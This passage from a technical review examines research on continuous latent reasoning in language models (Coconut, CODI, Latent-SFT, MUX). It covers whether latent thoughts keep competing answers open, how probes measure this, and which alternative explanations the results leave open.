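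Their third experiment tested whether Coconut learns superficial cues. They trained LLaMA 3 8B on questions that came with a passage related to the correct answer. Accuracy was nearly 100% with such a passage, 13% without one and almost zero when the passage pointed to a wrong answer. They attribute this to the continuous thoughts, because errors rose steeply once training introduced them. But any model might learn to rely on a cue that is always right during training, and the rise in errors could reflect more training. Separating these explanations would require an equally long training run with written steps.

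### Do competing answers persist?

Li and colleagues studied Coconut and CODI in GPT-2, Llama3-1B and Qwen3-4B, each with six thoughts. They replaced one thought at a time with zeros and measured how often the answer changed. For several models, it changed on 10% to 20% or more of school mathematics problems, but changes were mostly under 10% on commonsense questions. This difference between tasks is consistent with the early-stopping results. Zeroing some thoughts changed the answer much more often than zeroing others.

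They then measured how changing one thought affects the answer distribution at each later thought. In written reasoning, a step mostly affects the next step, while in continuous reasoning the influence often skips steps. In Coconut, early thoughts often affect the last one most. This could mean that the model commits to an answer early and passes it on, or that it keeps several answers open and selects one at the end.

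For their third question, Li and colleagues tested which of these happens, using the yes/no questions described earlier. The less likely answer looked weak when read with a fixed template, but its probability stayed higher until the last step when read with a probe. The probe also showed more competition between the answers in CODI than in Coconut. They suggest that rival answers may share much of their early computation, so information about both remains available while the output already favors one.

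A simpler explanation is that the two readings convert the same preference into different probabilities. Suppose a state favours "yes" over "no" by a score difference of 2. A softmax then gives "no" a probability of 0.12. If the other reading shrinks all score differences to a quarter, the difference becomes 0.5 and the probability of "no" roughly triples to 0.38, although the state is the same. The drop at the last step is better evidence of a change in the state, provided that the probe's scale stays the same across steps.

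That condition is uncertain because the paper describes the probe in two ways. In the main text, the probe inserts the vector into a specially written context and reads the next-token probabilities. In the appendix, the probe is a separate linear classifier for each step, trained to predict which answer the run will end with. A probability near 0.5 from such a classifier would mean only that the final answer isn't yet predictable, perhaps because the vector contains neither answer.

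Coconut makes no random choice when it feeds a vector back. Unless the researchers added noise, all runs on the same question would therefore have identical thoughts and differ only in how the model samples the written answer. Finding both answers among the runs would then show that the thoughts leave the outcome open, but not that they encode two separate answers. The test set is also small, with 229 questions before the researchers selected those with mixed answers.

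These results conflict little with the readings from fine-tuned GPT-2. Both studies find an early preference when they measure what the model would output. An alternative appears to persist only in the probe reading, so the disagreement comes mainly from the choice of measure.

### Training a model to produce mixtures

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2025) claim in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* that suitable training can make pretrained models reason in parallel. They agree that Soft Thinking follows a single path. They object to Coconut because its hidden states are distributed very differently from the token vectors a pretrained model has learned to receive, which may make the hidden states hard to process.

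Their method, Latent-SFT, first divides a written solution into segments. An encoder compresses the reasoning up to the end of each segment into a hidden state h. The model's output matrix W then turns this state into weights α, and the continuous thought is a mixture of token vectors e(k):

α = softmax(Wᵀh / τ)

z = sum of α(k) e(k) over all tokens k

The number τ controls how evenly the weights spread. A training loss makes sure a model can continue the solution from the question and these mixtures, without seeing the earlier written steps. Finally, the language model learns to produce the mixtures itself by minimizing the KL divergence between the target weights and its own predictions. The researchers add fresh random noise to the targets each time so that the model doesn't memorize them.

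The mixtures have the same mathematical form as in Soft Thinking, but the model learns to produce and use them. Deng and colleagues report better results than fine-tuning on written solutions across six mathematics benchmarks, with reasoning 2.7 to 5.5 times shorter. They attribute this to a superposition of several reasoning chains and argue that the vectors do more than compress a single chain.

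The higher entropy reported for continuous thoughts can't establish that a model is keeping several candidates open. One vector replaces several written tokens, so a compressed version of "10 × 3 = 30" could give weight to 10, 3 and 30 at once, even though all three belong to the same step of one solution. A thought containing numbers from different solutions would be better evidence, if removing either number affected only its own route. For 6 × (4 + 3), these could be 7, from adding 4 + 3 first, and 24, from multiplying 6 × 4 first.

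Rizvi-Martel and colleagues mention Latent-SFT but don't test it, so their negative results for Soft Thinking and Coconut don't refute it. The results disagree mostly because Latent-SFT trains a model to use mixtures, while their equal-weight experiments give mixtures to a model that has never learned to use them.

Later work has not settled the question. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which Coconut and CODI did not improve when given additional valid solutions to the same question. Their thoughts may not easily hold several solutions, or one solution per question may be enough. The paper proposes learning a distribution over reasoning vectors for each step instead of a single vector. Different runs could then follow different solutions, so no single vector would have to contain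 several candidates.

*MUX* (2026) stays closer to the original idea by training continuous tokens to be decodable by the output matrix and compatible with parallel search. This makes it easier to check which candidates a thought contains, but researchers would still have to remove the candidates one at a time to find out whether the model uses them to search.
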